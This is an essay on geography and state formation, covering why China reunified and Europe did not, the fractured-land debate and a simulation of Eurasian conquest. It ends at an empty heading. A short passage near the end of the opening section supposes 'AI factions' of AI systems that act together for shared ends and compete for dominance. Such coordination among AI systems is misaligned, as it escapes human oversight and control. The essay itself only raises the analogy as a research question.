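# Why Europe stayed divided and China united: geography, rival explanations, and what could replace terrain among AI factions

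## The historical record: one empire that returned and one that did not

Around 100 CE, Rome ruled the lands around the Mediterranean and much of Western Europe, and the Han dynasty ruled China. Both empires governed through professional officials and paid a standing army out of taxes. The Han dynasty ended in 220, and historians conventionally date the end of the western Roman Empire to 476. The Sui dynasty, founded in 581, reunified China by 589, and later dynasties reunified it again after later collapses. In Europe, the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half and for a time won back Italy and North Africa, but no state has since ruled most of the continent for long.

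Rome and the Han both fell, so what needs explaining is why only China's empire was rebuilt. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), the economist Mark Koyama places the turning point in the failure to restore a Europe-wide empire. He was reviewing *Escape from Rome*, in which the ancient historian Walter Scheidel writes that Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, while the greatest powers after it never ruled more than about 20 percent. Scheidel centres the split between the two histories on the sixth century and calls it the "First Great Divergence". He named it after the better-known Great Divergence of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when north-western Europe pulled ahead of China in wealth and power. Scheidel argues that the second divergence could not have happened without the first, and that claim is a large part of why economists care about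 the subject.

The usual name for Europe's condition is polycentrism, the lasting division of a region among several independent states, none able to rule the rest. The opposite is a hegemonic empire, a single state that controls most of a region's people and resources.

Scholars disagree about whether Europe or China is the exception. Scheidel thinks Europe is, because regions that had a very large state early on usually had one again later, as India and the Middle East did. He also thinks Rome's success was a bigger anomaly than the later failures to rebuild an empire in Europe. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, thinks China's early and persistent unity needs a special explanation and Europe's division does not. The disagreement matters because a good explanation of China's unity may not explain Europe's division.

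### Counting the years of unity

China's unity had long gaps. *States and Wars* (Chen and Ma 2023) records the states in and around China year by year from 221 BCE, when the ruler of Qin conquered the last of his rivals, to the end of the empire in 1911. The first long division in that record ran from 220 to 581 and included forty-five regimes, ten with capitals north of the Great Wall and thirty-five south of it. The second began when the Tang dynasty collapsed in 907 and lasted 364 years. As many as seventeen regimes existed side by side at first, and later a few large ones competed until the Mongols conquered them all. After that, division never lasted long. The fourteenth-century Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* opens with the thought that an empire long divided must unite and one long united must divide, which fits the centuries before the Mongol conquest better than those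 after it.

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) report that China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911, a count they take from Ko and Sng's 2013 study, *Regional Dependence and Political Centralization in Imperial China*. They call this record unparalleled in world history, though it amounts to only about 54 percent of the period.

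Other counts differ. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) covers only the years from 0 to 1800 and finds that a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of them, or 56 percent. A footnote in the paper's 2014 draft gives 935 years for the full span to 1911 if vassal states count as independent. That is 44 percent, so by this count China was divided for more of its imperial history than it was united. The 935 and 1,142 figures come from different scholars, so the treatment of vassals may not explain the whole gap.

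Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list three long periods of division after the first unification: 220 to 589, 907 to 960, and 1127 to 1279. These total 574 years, which would leave more than 1,550 years of unity. The stricter count of 1,142 years must therefore treat some 400 more years as divided, presumably years when a dynasty reigned but rebels or rivals held part of the country.

Scholars disagree about when China was united largely because they draw its borders differently. *The Fractured Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) lists the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) among China's major unifications. Chen and Ma place the same 167 years inside their second long division, because the Song existed alongside the Liao, a powerful non-Chinese state to the north. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues define China as the farming country south of the Great Wall.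 Chen and Ma use the borders of the Qing empire in 1820, close to the largest extent any Chinese empire reached, to include every state that contended for supremacy.

The historian Ge Jianxiong makes this point most forcefully in a 1999 essay, which appears in English in Wang and Li (2025), *Ge Jianxiong on "Chinese territory since ancient times"*. Ge argues that unity only means something within a stated territory, and that China's territory kept changing. The Qing did not fully incorporate Xinjiang, in the far west, until 1759. If unity requires one state to hold all the land the Qing eventually held, China was never united before that date. The narrower definition seems better for a comparison with Europe. Ko and colleagues point out that China south of the Great Wall covers about 2.8 million square kilometres and Europe west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste covers slightly more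 than 2.5 million, so the two regions are at least similar in size.

Scheidel uses a looser measure than unity. In a passage from his book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Escape from Rome*, he finds a "unipolar or hegemonic" system in East Asia for 68 percent of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, and a balanced system in Europe for 98 percent of the years from 1500 to 2000. A hegemonic system can include other states as long as one dominates, which is probably why his figure for East Asia is higher than 54 percent. The two percentages cover very different spans, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Scheidel adds that Europe was balanced at any time after the mature Roman Empire, so starting in 1500 does not seem to leave out a medieval hegemon.

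### What counts as a state

For Europe, the awkward case is the Holy Roman Empire, which could be counted as one state or as hundreds. It was a monarchy centred on Germany whose emperors claimed authority over many princes, bishops and free cities. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues apply the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as an organisation with a near-monopoly of violence over a fixed territory. They conclude that the empire was perhaps one state under Otto I (emperor 962–973) and most likely not under Francis I (emperor 1745–1765). The later empire falls far short of Weber's definition, since Prussia and Austria, whose rulers both held lands inside it, were at war with each other for much of Francis's reign.

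Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, use a similar rule of thumb, counting as a separate actor any body that acted on its own in dealings between states, especially if it controlled armed force. For a whole system, they ask whether one unit dominated most of it politically and militarily, and they accept that "most" is the best anyone can hope for. Even Rome had Picts, German tribes and the Parthian Empire on its borders.

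The answer greatly affects any count of states. In the dataset that Ko and colleagues use, Europe goes from 37 states in 600 to 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, while fewer than 80 states ruled all or part of China over the whole period from 0 to 1800. But the dataset leaves out many small territories, and the Holy Roman Empire alone may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states. In a passage quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Geography and Chinese History*, the geographer Jared Diamond puts the number of European statelets at 1,000 in the fourteenth century and 500 in 1500. His fourteenth-century figure is roughly nine times the dataset's figure for 1300. All of these counts support the claim that Europe was more divided than China, but they don't support much beyond that.

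### The Herfindahl index

A better measure weighs states by size. The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares of a region held by each state:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here N is the number of states and each s is one state's share, as a fraction of 1. A single state with everything gives 1, and many tiny states give a number near 0. Five equal states hold 0.2 each, which squares to 0.04, so the total is 0.2. Three states with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. Squaring gives large states more weight, and in the three-state example the largest state contributes about nine-tenths of the total.

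Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compute the shares from land, but the formula works as well with people, so Scheidel's population figures allow a rough comparison of Europe under Rome and afterward. Rome held more than 80 percent of Europe's population, which alone put the index above 0.64. If no later state held more than 20 percent, the index could not have risen above 0.2, the value for five equal states, and in practice it must have been well below that.

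The index is also much less sensitive than a count of states to whether the Holy Roman Empire is treated as one state or many. Suppose, for illustration, that the empire covered a quarter of the region. It would add 0.0625 to the index as one state and almost nothing as 1,000 equal statelets. The choice of definition therefore changes the number of states by 999 and the index by about 0.06.

The index has limitations too. Two equal rivals score 0.5, close to the 0.54 of the three-state example, even though the first case is a stand-off and the second has a state big enough to threaten the others. A single value also describes only one moment, while China is distinctive for how the index changes over time, falling with each collapse and then climbing back towards 1.

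### Why a pattern might last

In international relations, balancing means weaker states joining forces against the strongest one. The European coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon are the standard examples. Bandwagoning means weaker states siding with the strongest one because resistance looks hopeless. Kaufman and colleagues apply the distinction strictly, so a state that allies with the would-be hegemon to hurt a local rival is bandwagoning, regardless of how it views that rival.

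In Scheidel's survey of failed attempts at European empire, division became more entrenched as the centuries passed. Koyama reads this as path dependence, in which an early outcome makes later outcomes of the same kind more likely. Chen and Ma make a similar argument about China, where the ideal of a single ruler for "all under heaven" and the habit of direct rule by officials outlasted the conditions that produced them. If both arguments are right, small early causes, compounded over a thousand years, could have produced the whole contrast between Europe and China, which makes it harder to say how much any one cause mattered.

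Scholars have proposed many explanations for why Europe stayed divided and China united, and the oldest are geographic. Montesquieu attributed European liberty to geography in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues trace the idea that broken terrain kept Europe divided to his contemporary David Hume. Diamond wrote the best-known modern version, in which the barriers are mountains, forests and an indented coastline. Another geographic explanation is that northern China has one great productive plain, while Europe's good farmland is scattered. Ko and colleagues emphasize the steppe, the grassland whose mounted nomads threatened China from one direction, while Europe faced smaller threats from several. Scheidel also gives the steppe a large role, and argues that Rome rose under conditions that never recurred. The economic historian Philip Hoffman treats war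 among rulers as a tournament that eliminated states that could not compete and improved the weapons of those that could. Institutional explanations include the Catholic Church, which played rulers off against one another, and a tax system that Chinese dynasties could rebuild and Rome's successors let lapse. The political scientist Victoria Hui denies that China was destined for unity and regards Europe's division as a highly contingent outcome of strategy and luck.

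Some of these explanations can be true together. A mountain range can protect a small kingdom long enough for its neighbours to learn to ally with it, and from then on both the mountains and the alliance protect it.

The same question arises about AI factions, which are groups of AI systems that act together for shared ends and compete with other such groups. If several came to exist, much would depend on whether they stayed separate, and on whether one that gained dominance and then lost it would be likely to regain it. None of these historians was considering AI factions, so the comparison is only an inference from the history. Its weakness is that many of the causes just listed are geographic, and software running on shared networks has no mountains to protect it.

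## Mountains, coasts and distance

Terrain can keep a region divided only if it stops one ruler from conquering the rest. The simplest way it could do this is by weakening an army before it arrives. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding assumed that a state is strongest at home and loses strength with every kilometre its army travels. He called the rate of this loss the loss-of-strength gradient.

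Boulding reduced the world to two countries on a line, as Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, explain, and drew each country's military power as a height above its own point that slopes down with distance. Suppose country A has home strength H_A, country B has home strength H_B, D kilometres separate them, and each loses c units of strength per kilometre. A's army reaches B with strength H_A − cD, so A can conquer B only if

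H_A − H_B > cD

A can defeat B on B's home ground only if its lead in home strength exceeds what its army loses on the road. If A has 100 units, B has 70, and an army loses 20 units over the 400 kilometres between them, A arrives with 80 and wins. If there is also a mountain range halfway, where any army loses another 40 units, A arrives with 40 and fails. The range also becomes the border, because A is stronger on one side of it and B on the other. The same range behind A's capital would make no difference, since no army would have to cross it.

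In practice, how quickly an army's strength falls with distance depends on the route and the means of transport, so distance should be measured by how hard it is to move and feed troops. A sea may therefore block an invader or give it a faster route.

Terrain can also protect separate centres of power. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, researchers have long argued that early states needed productive farmland, a food surplus that rulers could seize, and natural boundaries that helped them seize it. Farming states had trouble controlling hill country, where forcing people to obey took too many resources. A region with several fertile areas, each behind its own barrier, could therefore support several rulers. Rival rulers might not last long where there is only one core region, a compact, productive area that gives its ruler enough resources to conquer the neighbours.

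### Diamond and Kennedy

Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) compares the islands, coastlines and mountains of Europe and China. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call the mountains the most important part of his case. In the version The Scholar's Stage quotes, Diamond argues that Britain and Ireland were large enough to assert their independence, while Taiwan and Hainan are each less than half the size of Ireland, and Japan was too far from the mainland to have a similar role to Britain's. He counts five large European peninsulas that were almost as isolated as islands: Greece, Italy, Iberia, Denmark, and Norway with Sweden. China's coast is much smoother, and only the Korean peninsula became important in its own right. The Alps, the Pyrenees, the Carpathians and the mountains on Norway's border divide Europe, and Diamond considers China's mountains east of the Tibetan plateau less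 formidable.

The argument is now called the fractured-land hypothesis. Land is fractured when mountains, seas or gaps in good farmland split it into areas that can each support a state. Diamond's point about islands seems the weakest part of the argument, since Ireland, one of his two examples, spent centuries under English rule.

The historian Paul Kennedy had made a similar case in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He wrote that Europe had no enormous plains for an empire of horsemen to overrun, and no broad river valleys full of easily conquered peasants. Mountains and forests separated its population centres, so even a determined warlord struggled to control them all, and outsiders like the Mongols would have too. This allowed local kingdoms, highland clans and leagues of towns to survive.

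Kennedy also thought that Europe's varied climate gave its regions different things to sell, and that traders moved timber, grain, wine, wool and herrings cheaply along its rivers and coasts. This is in tension with Diamond's argument that Europe's peninsulas helped keep it divided, because soldiers could travel by the same routes.

### China's mountains

Hoffman objected to Diamond's argument on the grounds that China is more mountainous than Europe. By his figures, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report, mountains cover over 37 percent of modern China and little more than 10 percent of Europe. Modern China includes Tibet, but China is still more mountainous without it. In China proper, the traditional farming country south of the Great Wall and east of the Tibetan plateau, more than 33 percent of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent in Europe. If the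 mere presence of mountains prevented empires, China should have been more divided than Europe.

Tanner Greer, who writes The Scholar's Stage, makes the same objection from China's regional geography. He divides eastern China into five parts:

- the Central Plain, along the lower Yellow River
- Guanzhong, the higher country to its west around the Wei River, which armies from the plain could enter only by a few mountain passes
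- the Sichuan Basin, ringed by mountains, with entrances from the north and along the Yangtze
- the lower Yangtze, as flat as the Central Plain but with twice the rainfall and different crops
- the Southern Hills, running down to Vietnam, parts of which no dynasty fully incorporated until the Qing

When dynasties fell, these regions could become states. After the Han collapse, Liu Bei built the kingdom of Shu in the Sichuan Basin, the Sun family held Wu behind the Yangtze, and the warlord Cao Cao took the north. Cao Cao needed a fleet to go any further, but his enemies burned it with fireships at the Battle of Red Cliffs, and he had to give up hope of ruling all of China. Some nine centuries later, the Song dynasty lost the Central Plain to invaders from Manchuria and held out behind the Huai, a much smaller river than the Yangtze.

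Greer concludes that China united in spite of its geography. His examples prove the slightly narrower point that China did have barriers. They also support Diamond's belief that barriers protect separate states, because the rulers of Shu and Wu sheltered behind theirs for decades. This leaves the question of why Chinese rulers kept getting across them.

Greer also points out that in 500 CE, Europe had a longer history of unified empire than China. The coasts and mountains were the same then as a thousand years later, and Rome had already built an empire on the same terrain. A defender of Diamond can answer that fixed terrain only tilts the odds, so we should expect some exceptions. But fixed terrain cannot by itself explain why China's periods of division became shorter over the centuries. Greer thinks each dynasty left behind institutions and public works that made the next one easier to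 build, an argument from path dependence.

### Open plains and inland seas

In *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, Turchin (2020) accepts that mountains divide people but doubts that they divide most of Europe. North of the Pyrenees, Alps and Carpathians, the North European Plain runs from Bordeaux through Germany and Poland into Russia, and Turchin finds no significant barrier to armies along it. Russian and German armies took Paris, and Polish and French armies took Moscow. None of these conquests produced lasting unity, but terrain does not easily explain why. The plain also counts against Kennedy's claim that Europe had none like it.

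Turchin's Chinese example is Xian, in the Guanzhong region that Greer discusses. It was the capital of Qin, the first state to unify China, and of many later dynasties, and mountains cut it off from the rest of the country. Some Chinese historians believe it became a centre of unification because the mountains gave a conqueror a secure base from which to expand. If they are right, a barrier can help to build an empire. This is hard to explain with Boulding's model, because mountains should weaken an army marching out as much as one marching in. The model could plausibly be extended by assuming that a ruler with a safe home can leave fewer troops behind and choose when to fight. Turchin also reasons that if flat ground were decisive, China's unifiers should have come mainly from the Yangtze valley or the lower Yellow River. Most came from the north and north-west, which he attributes to the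 steppe.

Turchin is equally sceptical that coastlines kept Europe divided. The Mediterranean carried crops, ideas, goods and armies, and the city of Rome, with around a million people at its height, depended on grain shipped from Egypt and North Africa. States continued to rule land across the sea after Rome fell. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires each ruled much of its shoreline, Spain held Italian territory for centuries, and France conquered Algeria. Turchin also regards the Baltic as a connector, and he points out that having a separate country on each peninsula, as Europe does today, is historically unusual.

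The English Channel is a better example for Diamond. Paris and London are about 400 kilometres apart, and France and England fought for centuries without either absorbing the other. The effect of a sea probably depends on who controls it. A state whose fleet has no rival can use the water as a road, as Rome did, but a state facing a hostile fleet may find a narrow strait harder to cross than a wide plain.

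Diamond and Turchin also draw opposite conclusions from the same rivers. Diamond says the Yangtze and the Yellow River bind China together from east to west, and that the links between them are relatively easy, while the Rhine and the Danube connect less of Europe. Turchin thinks the rivers put China at a disadvantage, because both main ones run from west to east, which made it very difficult to move heavy goods north or south, whereas Europe's rivers run in every direction. China's rulers solved this problem with the 1,776-kilometre Grand Canal, but only a government that already ruled both ends could have built it. Turchin therefore has the stronger argument about how China first united, though once the canal existed, it could help later rulers hold the country together.

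### Location matters more than amount

The best reply to Hoffman comes from Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, who argue that what matters is where the mountains are, which his figures don't measure. Europe's mountains stand near the centre of the western half of the continent, where they separate Spain and Italy from France and make Switzerland and Austria difficult to conquer. Even twentieth-century armies found such ground hard to take. Italy and Austria-Hungary fought twelve battles along the Isonzo, on the edge of the Alps, during the First World War, and in the Second World War the Swiss planned to retreat into their central mountains if Germany invaded.

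China's highest and roughest terrain is mostly in the south and west. The Taihang Mountains close off the Central Plain on the west and the Changbai Mountains separate it from Korea, but the plain itself is flat apart from a few ranges such as the Taishan in Shandong. A ruler who held the plain could gather a great many resources without crossing a serious barrier. The same logic applies in Boulding's model, where a mountain range matters only if it lies between two rivals. Most of the mountains in Hoffman's count are at the edges of the Central Plain or beyond it.

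That refutes the argument from percentages. It also weakens Greer's case, since Sichuan and the Southern Hills could be hard to reach without being strong enough to threaten the Central Plain. It accounts less well for Guanzhong, which lay outside the plain and conquered it.

It does not answer Turchin's point about northern Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list the British Isles, Scandinavia, Iberia and Italy as separate cores, and sea or mountains set each of these apart. But they also say that France, the Low Countries, Germany and Poland share one plain. Terrain can explain why a ruler of that plain might have failed to take Spain or Britain, but not why nobody held the plain itself for long. The explanation for that may be the quality and distribution of its farmland. Diamond leaves room for this when he says that none of Europe's scattered core areas was big enough to dominate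 the others for long, which is a claim about productivity and size as much as about mountains.

### Where European borders run

If terrain stopped conquerors, borders should tend to lie on difficult ground. The economists Kitamura and Lagerlöf tested this for Europe and the surrounding areas in *Geography and State Fragmentation* (2020). They divided the map into grid cells and recorded the borders between sovereign states in each cell from 1500 to the present. Borders tended to lie in rugged and mountainous terrain, beside rivers, and in rainy areas.

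An earlier version of the paper, in the 2016 thesis *Land, Power and Technology*, also compares each cell with its neighbours, which removes broad regional differences, such as those between Scandinavia and the Balkans. Cells with more rivers and rougher ground than their neighbours still had more borders, but the effect of land suited to rain-fed farming reversed, so that part of the pattern looks less trustworthy. More tellingly, a border between a large state and a small one was less likely to survive than a border between equals, but the difference was smaller in rugged terrain, as one would expect if mountains protected weaker states.

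Kitamura and Lagerlöf then studied battles directly in *Cities, Conflict, and Corridors* (2021). They collected 685 battles fought between 1525 and 1913 by eleven pairs of European great powers, and divided the map into 1,450 cells of one degree of latitude by one of longitude. For each pair, they marked a corridor within 50 kilometres of the shortest line between the two capitals. Battles were more common in the corridor than elsewhere, but less so where it met sea, marsh or land averaging more than 800 metres above sea level. The marsh result was the least secure. France and Russia, with few obstacles between them, fought close to the direct line, while France and England often fought far from either capital, in places such as Ireland and Spain.

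Their explanation uses a model in which two rulers each choose where to put a capital on a line of length 1. The border falls halfway between the capitals, so a ruler who moves closer to the rival gains land but becomes less safe. Safety depends on effective distance, E, which combines the physical distance d with a number g, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the terrain separates the two:

E = d^(1−g)

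The capitals end up β(1−g) apart, where β is the weight that rulers put on safety and g is the roughness of the terrain. With β at 0.5 and g at 0.3, they are 0.35 apart and the effective distance is about 0.48. If g rises to 0.6, they are only 0.2 apart, but the effective distance increases to about 0.53. Rougher terrain therefore lets rival governments sit closer together and still be safer. It also makes rulers less willing to merge their states, although mergers in the model happen by agreement, whereas Qin united China by conquest.

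European capitals in 1800 partly fit the prediction. Those with more sea or marsh between them were closer together. Mountains, the barrier Diamond relies on most, had no such effect, and in some versions of the test capitals with more mountains between them were further apart. Mountains did matter in a larger test of 215,495 pairs of cities with more than 5,000 inhabitants in 1800. At a given distance, two cities were less likely to belong to the same state in 1900 if mountains, seas or marshes lay between them, although the marsh result was again fragile. The findings were broadly similar for cities that already existed in 800, which makes it less likely that they arose simply because modern states shaped the cities' growth. The evidence from battles was weaker for 1914–1945, probably because better transport made terrain less of an obstacle. A 2025 version of the study, *Battles and Capitals*,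 keeps the main conclusions.

Some borders follow a river or a ridge even though no army stopped there. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, who studied the partition of Africa, found that negotiators used major bodies of water as focal points, obvious places on which both sides could agree. Nationalism has also moved borders in Europe. Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2025) argue in *Shaping states into nations* that it has created pressure since the nineteenth century to redraw them along ethnic lines. Mountains may have helped to separate the ethnic groups in the first place, but that would be a slower and less military process than the one Boulding described.

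A larger problem is that all of Kitamura and Lagerlöf's evidence comes from Europe and its surroundings, so it shows where borders formed in a region that was already divided, but not that the region would have united if it had fewer mountains. The borders of China's Three Kingdoms also followed rivers and mountains, yet China reunited.

### What the verbal arguments leave open

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues criticize both sides for relying on verbal arguments, which cannot show how rough the ground must be to prevent unification, or how much of the outcome was luck. Perhaps China's early rulers were luckier or more able than Europe's.

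The writers also disagree about whether a given feature favors unity or division. They credit mountains with protecting both an independent Switzerland and the conquerors based at Xian. Diamond argues that the Mediterranean isolates peninsulas, while Turchin argues that it connects them. Because everyone in this debate already knows which region united, it is easy to choose the reading that fits. A fairer test would decide in advance how hard each kind of terrain is to cross, then run many computer simulations of states fighting over the map, as Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues did.

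## A simulation of state formation across Eurasia

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state. In their simulation, states fight over one cell at a time, so some grow and others disappear. The same rules apply everywhere, and none refers to China or Europe. Chance determines when wars break out and who wins them, so they ran the simulation 30 times. An outcome that appears in every run, not just a few, is probably due to the map rather than luck.

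Each cell has a radius of 28 kilometres, the distance a healthy adult can walk on flat ground in seven hours. The simulation uses this size because it is roughly the area that the simplest state could watch over and defend with Bronze Age technology. Eurasia, which here includes North Africa, has 28,822 cells, of which 1,415 are in China south of the Great Wall and 1,285 are in western Europe.

The simulation starts in 1000 BCE, when almost all of Eurasia was politically fragmented, and ends in 1500, as ocean voyages were beginning to connect the continents. Each of its 500 periods lasts five years, close to the median length of many wars.

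### How wars start

Each cell has a productivity, y, which stands for the food a ruler could use to support an army. The model estimates y from the most calories that any cereal known on the cell's continent before Columbus could yield there. At the start, a cell can use only part of this potential, equal to the share of its soil deposited by rivers, because early farmers could work such soil with primitive tools. The rest gradually becomes available by 1500.

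In each period, a cell starts a border conflict with probability

y / y_max

where y_max is the productivity of the best cell on the map. The best cell therefore starts a conflict in every period, while a cell with a tenth of its productivity starts one about every 50 years. The idea is that rich land is more tempting to seize. Only one of the cell's six borders is affected, and a rich neighbour is a likelier opponent than a poor one. For an inland cell, the chance of fighting a particular neighbour is that neighbour's share of the combined productivity of all six.

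If the same state holds both cells, nothing changes. If different states hold them, they go to war, and the winner takes only the loser's cell.

### Barriers buy time

A contest function, which is a formula that turns the resources of two rivals into each one's chance of winning, decides the war. If states A and B are fighting, A wins with probability

P(A wins) = Y_A / [(Y_A + Y_B) × (1 + T)]

Y_A and Y_B are the total productivity of all the cells each state holds. The obstacle term T is the larger of the two cells' obstacle values, which are 0 on flat ground in a mild climate and rise with rough terrain, heat and cold. The chance that neither side wins is T / (1 + T).

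The simulation measures ruggedness by the standard deviation of elevation within a cell, so a flat, high plateau scores low. This is a better measure of what stops an army than Hoffman's share of land above 1,000 metres. The simulation sets T at 2 for a cell that is more rugged than 90% of the others. That number comes from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who estimated that defending multiplies an army's power by 1.3 and that difficult ground or weather multiplies it by another 1.5. Together these make a defender about twice as strong as an otherwise equal attacker, so the defender should hold out two times in three.

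The formula gives these results for a single war:

| Resources of A and B | Terrain | A wins | B wins | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Flat, T = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Equal | Rugged, T = 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3 to 1 | Flat, T = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | Rugged, T = 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the stronger state wins only a quarter of the time, but it is still three times as likely to win as its rival. Terrain divides both sides' chances by 1 + T, so the odds between them stay the same. But it increases the average number of wars they must fight to produce a winner, which is also 1 + T. On flat ground the first war always produces a winner, while in the rugged cell it takes three wars on average. If a cell starts a war every 50 years, the average time until one side wins rises from 50 years to 150.

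In Boulding's model, distance and mountains could protect a weaker state permanently. In this simulation, barriers can only delay a decisive war. However high the mountains are, a state with 100 units of resources wins 59 percent of its decisive wars against a neighbour with 70.

Timing can still determine which states survive, because each conquest makes a state more likely to win the next. Suppose two states each hold ten equally productive cells on a plain. Their chances are even, but if one takes five cells from the other, it leads by 15 to 5 and wins three-quarters of the time. On rugged ground the odds would be the same, but reaching that lead would take about three times as long. One state therefore tends to dominate a plain while the surrounding hills are still divided among many small ones. By the time the large state reaches the hills, its lead may be so great that the terrain can't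 hold it off for long.

### Seas, several fronts and secession

In the simulation, seas slow conquest in two ways. States can fight across water only if they are within about 330 kilometres of each other, which is enough to cross the English Channel or the Korea Strait, or to cross the Mediterranean in stages along islands and coasts. Within that range, wars across water are only a tenth as likely as wars on land. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose that figure because about 10 percent of the historical battles listed on Wikipedia were sea battles. When a conflict arises, a coastal cell with three land borders and three sea borders therefore has a 50 percent chance of fighting on land, a 5 percent chance of fighting across the sea, and a 45 percent chance of not fighting. An indented coastline has many cells like this, so its states take longer to merge.

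A state divided by water also fights at less than full strength, because it can send only a third of the resources on one side across to the other. If it has 90 units on the mainland and 30 on an island, it can defend the island with about 60 and the mainland with about 100.

A state that fights several wars at once must divide its resources in proportion to each enemy's strength. A state with 90 units facing rivals with 30 and 60 would send 30 against the first and 60 against the second, giving it only an even chance in each war. This puts a state with enemies on all sides at a disadvantage, even though the enemies never coordinate.

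Finally, border cells can break away. The chance that one does so in a given period is

P(secession) = β × T_c × B

T_c is the cell's obstacle value, B is the number of border cells in the whole state, and β is 0.00001. A cell with no obstacles never secedes. A rugged cell with T_c = 2 in a state with 100 border cells has a 0.2 percent chance of seceding. If all 100 border cells are like it, the state loses about 10 cells every 250 years. With 200 such border cells, the state loses about 40 over the same period, because each cell is twice as likely to secede and there are twice as many.

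This penalises long, straggling states much more than compact ones. A state covering all of Europe would have to conquer about 90 cells every 250 years to replace its losses, while one covering China would need about 22. If the terrain on their borders is similar, a fourfold difference in losses means the European state has about twice as many border cells. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues kept β low so that secession would not be the main cause of Europe's division. In the 2020 version of the paper, they turned secession off and Europe still stayed divided.

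### The baseline runs

China's average Herfindahl index passes 0.5 after about 300 periods, around the year 500, and approaches 1 by the end of the simulation. Europe's is still about 0.2 in 1500, the value that five equal states would produce.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also describe one run in detail. In 750 BCE, almost every cell is still independent, but a few larger states have formed in northern China. By 500 CE, one state holds the north of China and part of the south, while Europe has states that look roughly like Spain and France. Europe also has a small kingdom in north-western Iberia, where the Suebi, a Germanic people, had a kingdom in reality. By 1500, the Chinese state has expanded towards Vietnam, and Europe has an almost united Iberia, a larger France, and separate states in England, Scotland and Ireland. These resemblances are striking, but a single run is weak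 evidence because the borders depend so heavily on chance.

The sizes of the simulated states are a better test. In China, one state soon becomes far larger than the rest. In Europe, several medium-sized states emerge together, and the gap between the largest and the fifth largest never becomes as wide as in China. A theory of mountains and coasts could easily have predicted hundreds of tiny European states instead. The simulation produces that kind of fragmentation in Southeast Asia, where the climate is tropical and the terrain rugged. Large states also emerge regularly in northern India and the Middle East, but only China unifies completely. In India, the Deccan plateau and the heat of the south hold back conquerors from the north.

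The simulation matches the timing of China's unification less well. Qin unified China in 221 BCE, which is about period 156, but the simulated index doesn't reach 0.5 until about period 300. The paper's explanation is that much of southern China lay outside the early empire, and that Yunnan, in the far south-west, did not officially become part of China until 1276. This helps to explain why the index takes so long to approach 1. It is less helpful in explaining the delay in reaching 0.5, because a state can reach that level with about 71 percent of the land, and the Han empire arguably held that much centuries before 500 CE.

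In the 2020 version, China's index passed 0.75 after about 250 periods, or 1,250 years. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues started the simulation between 1200 and 1000 BCE, which puts that point at about 50 to 250 CE. They placed it between 200 BCE and the start of the common era, which made this version seem to fit the date better. The simulation therefore predicts that China unified before Europe much better than it predicts when.

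### Removing the terrain, the farmland or both

To find out what causes the difference, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues changed the map and ran the simulation again. In one set of runs, they removed every obstacle, so that mountains, heat and cold had no effect and crossing the sea was as easy as crossing a plain. In another, they kept the obstacles but made every cell equally productive. In a third, they removed the obstacles and made every cell equally productive.

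| Runs | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Index passes 0.5 near period 300 and approaches 1 | Index stays near 0.2 |
| No obstacles | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later |
| Equal farmland | Almost the same as the baseline | Almost the same as the baseline |
| No obstacles and equal farmland | Unifies at about the same pace as Europe | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

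They conclude from these runs that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast. With equal farmland everywhere, the obstacles alone still unite China and divide Europe. But when the obstacles are removed, China still unifies first, because its most productive land is compact and lets a dominant state form sooner than Europe's scattered land does. The two regions keep pace with each other only when both differences are removed.

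The paper concludes that the location of productive land could by itself produce lasting division in Europe, but the runs show only that it could delay unification by a few centuries. Without obstacles, the pattern of farmland explains why China united first, but an empire from Eastern Europe eventually conquers the West. In the simulation, Europe stays divided only if something gets in the way of armies.

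In the simulation, climate accounts for some of Europe's division, as do mountains. With only the effects of heat and cold removed, China still unifies faster than Europe, but Europe ends up more united than in the baseline. Cold probably slows simulated conquest across the northern and eastern parts of the North European Plain, which has few mountains and which Turchin describes as having no significant barriers.

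The 2020 version also treated forests as an obstacle, with half the weight of a sea channel or a severe climate. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues noted that forest covered about 90 percent of Germany in 750. When they removed forests along with heat and cold, Europe became somewhat more united, which they attributed to the forest's position in the middle of the continent. The 2023 version leaves forests out and Europe still doesn't unite, so forests may have helped keep it divided, but the result doesn't depend on them.

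### How fragile are the results?

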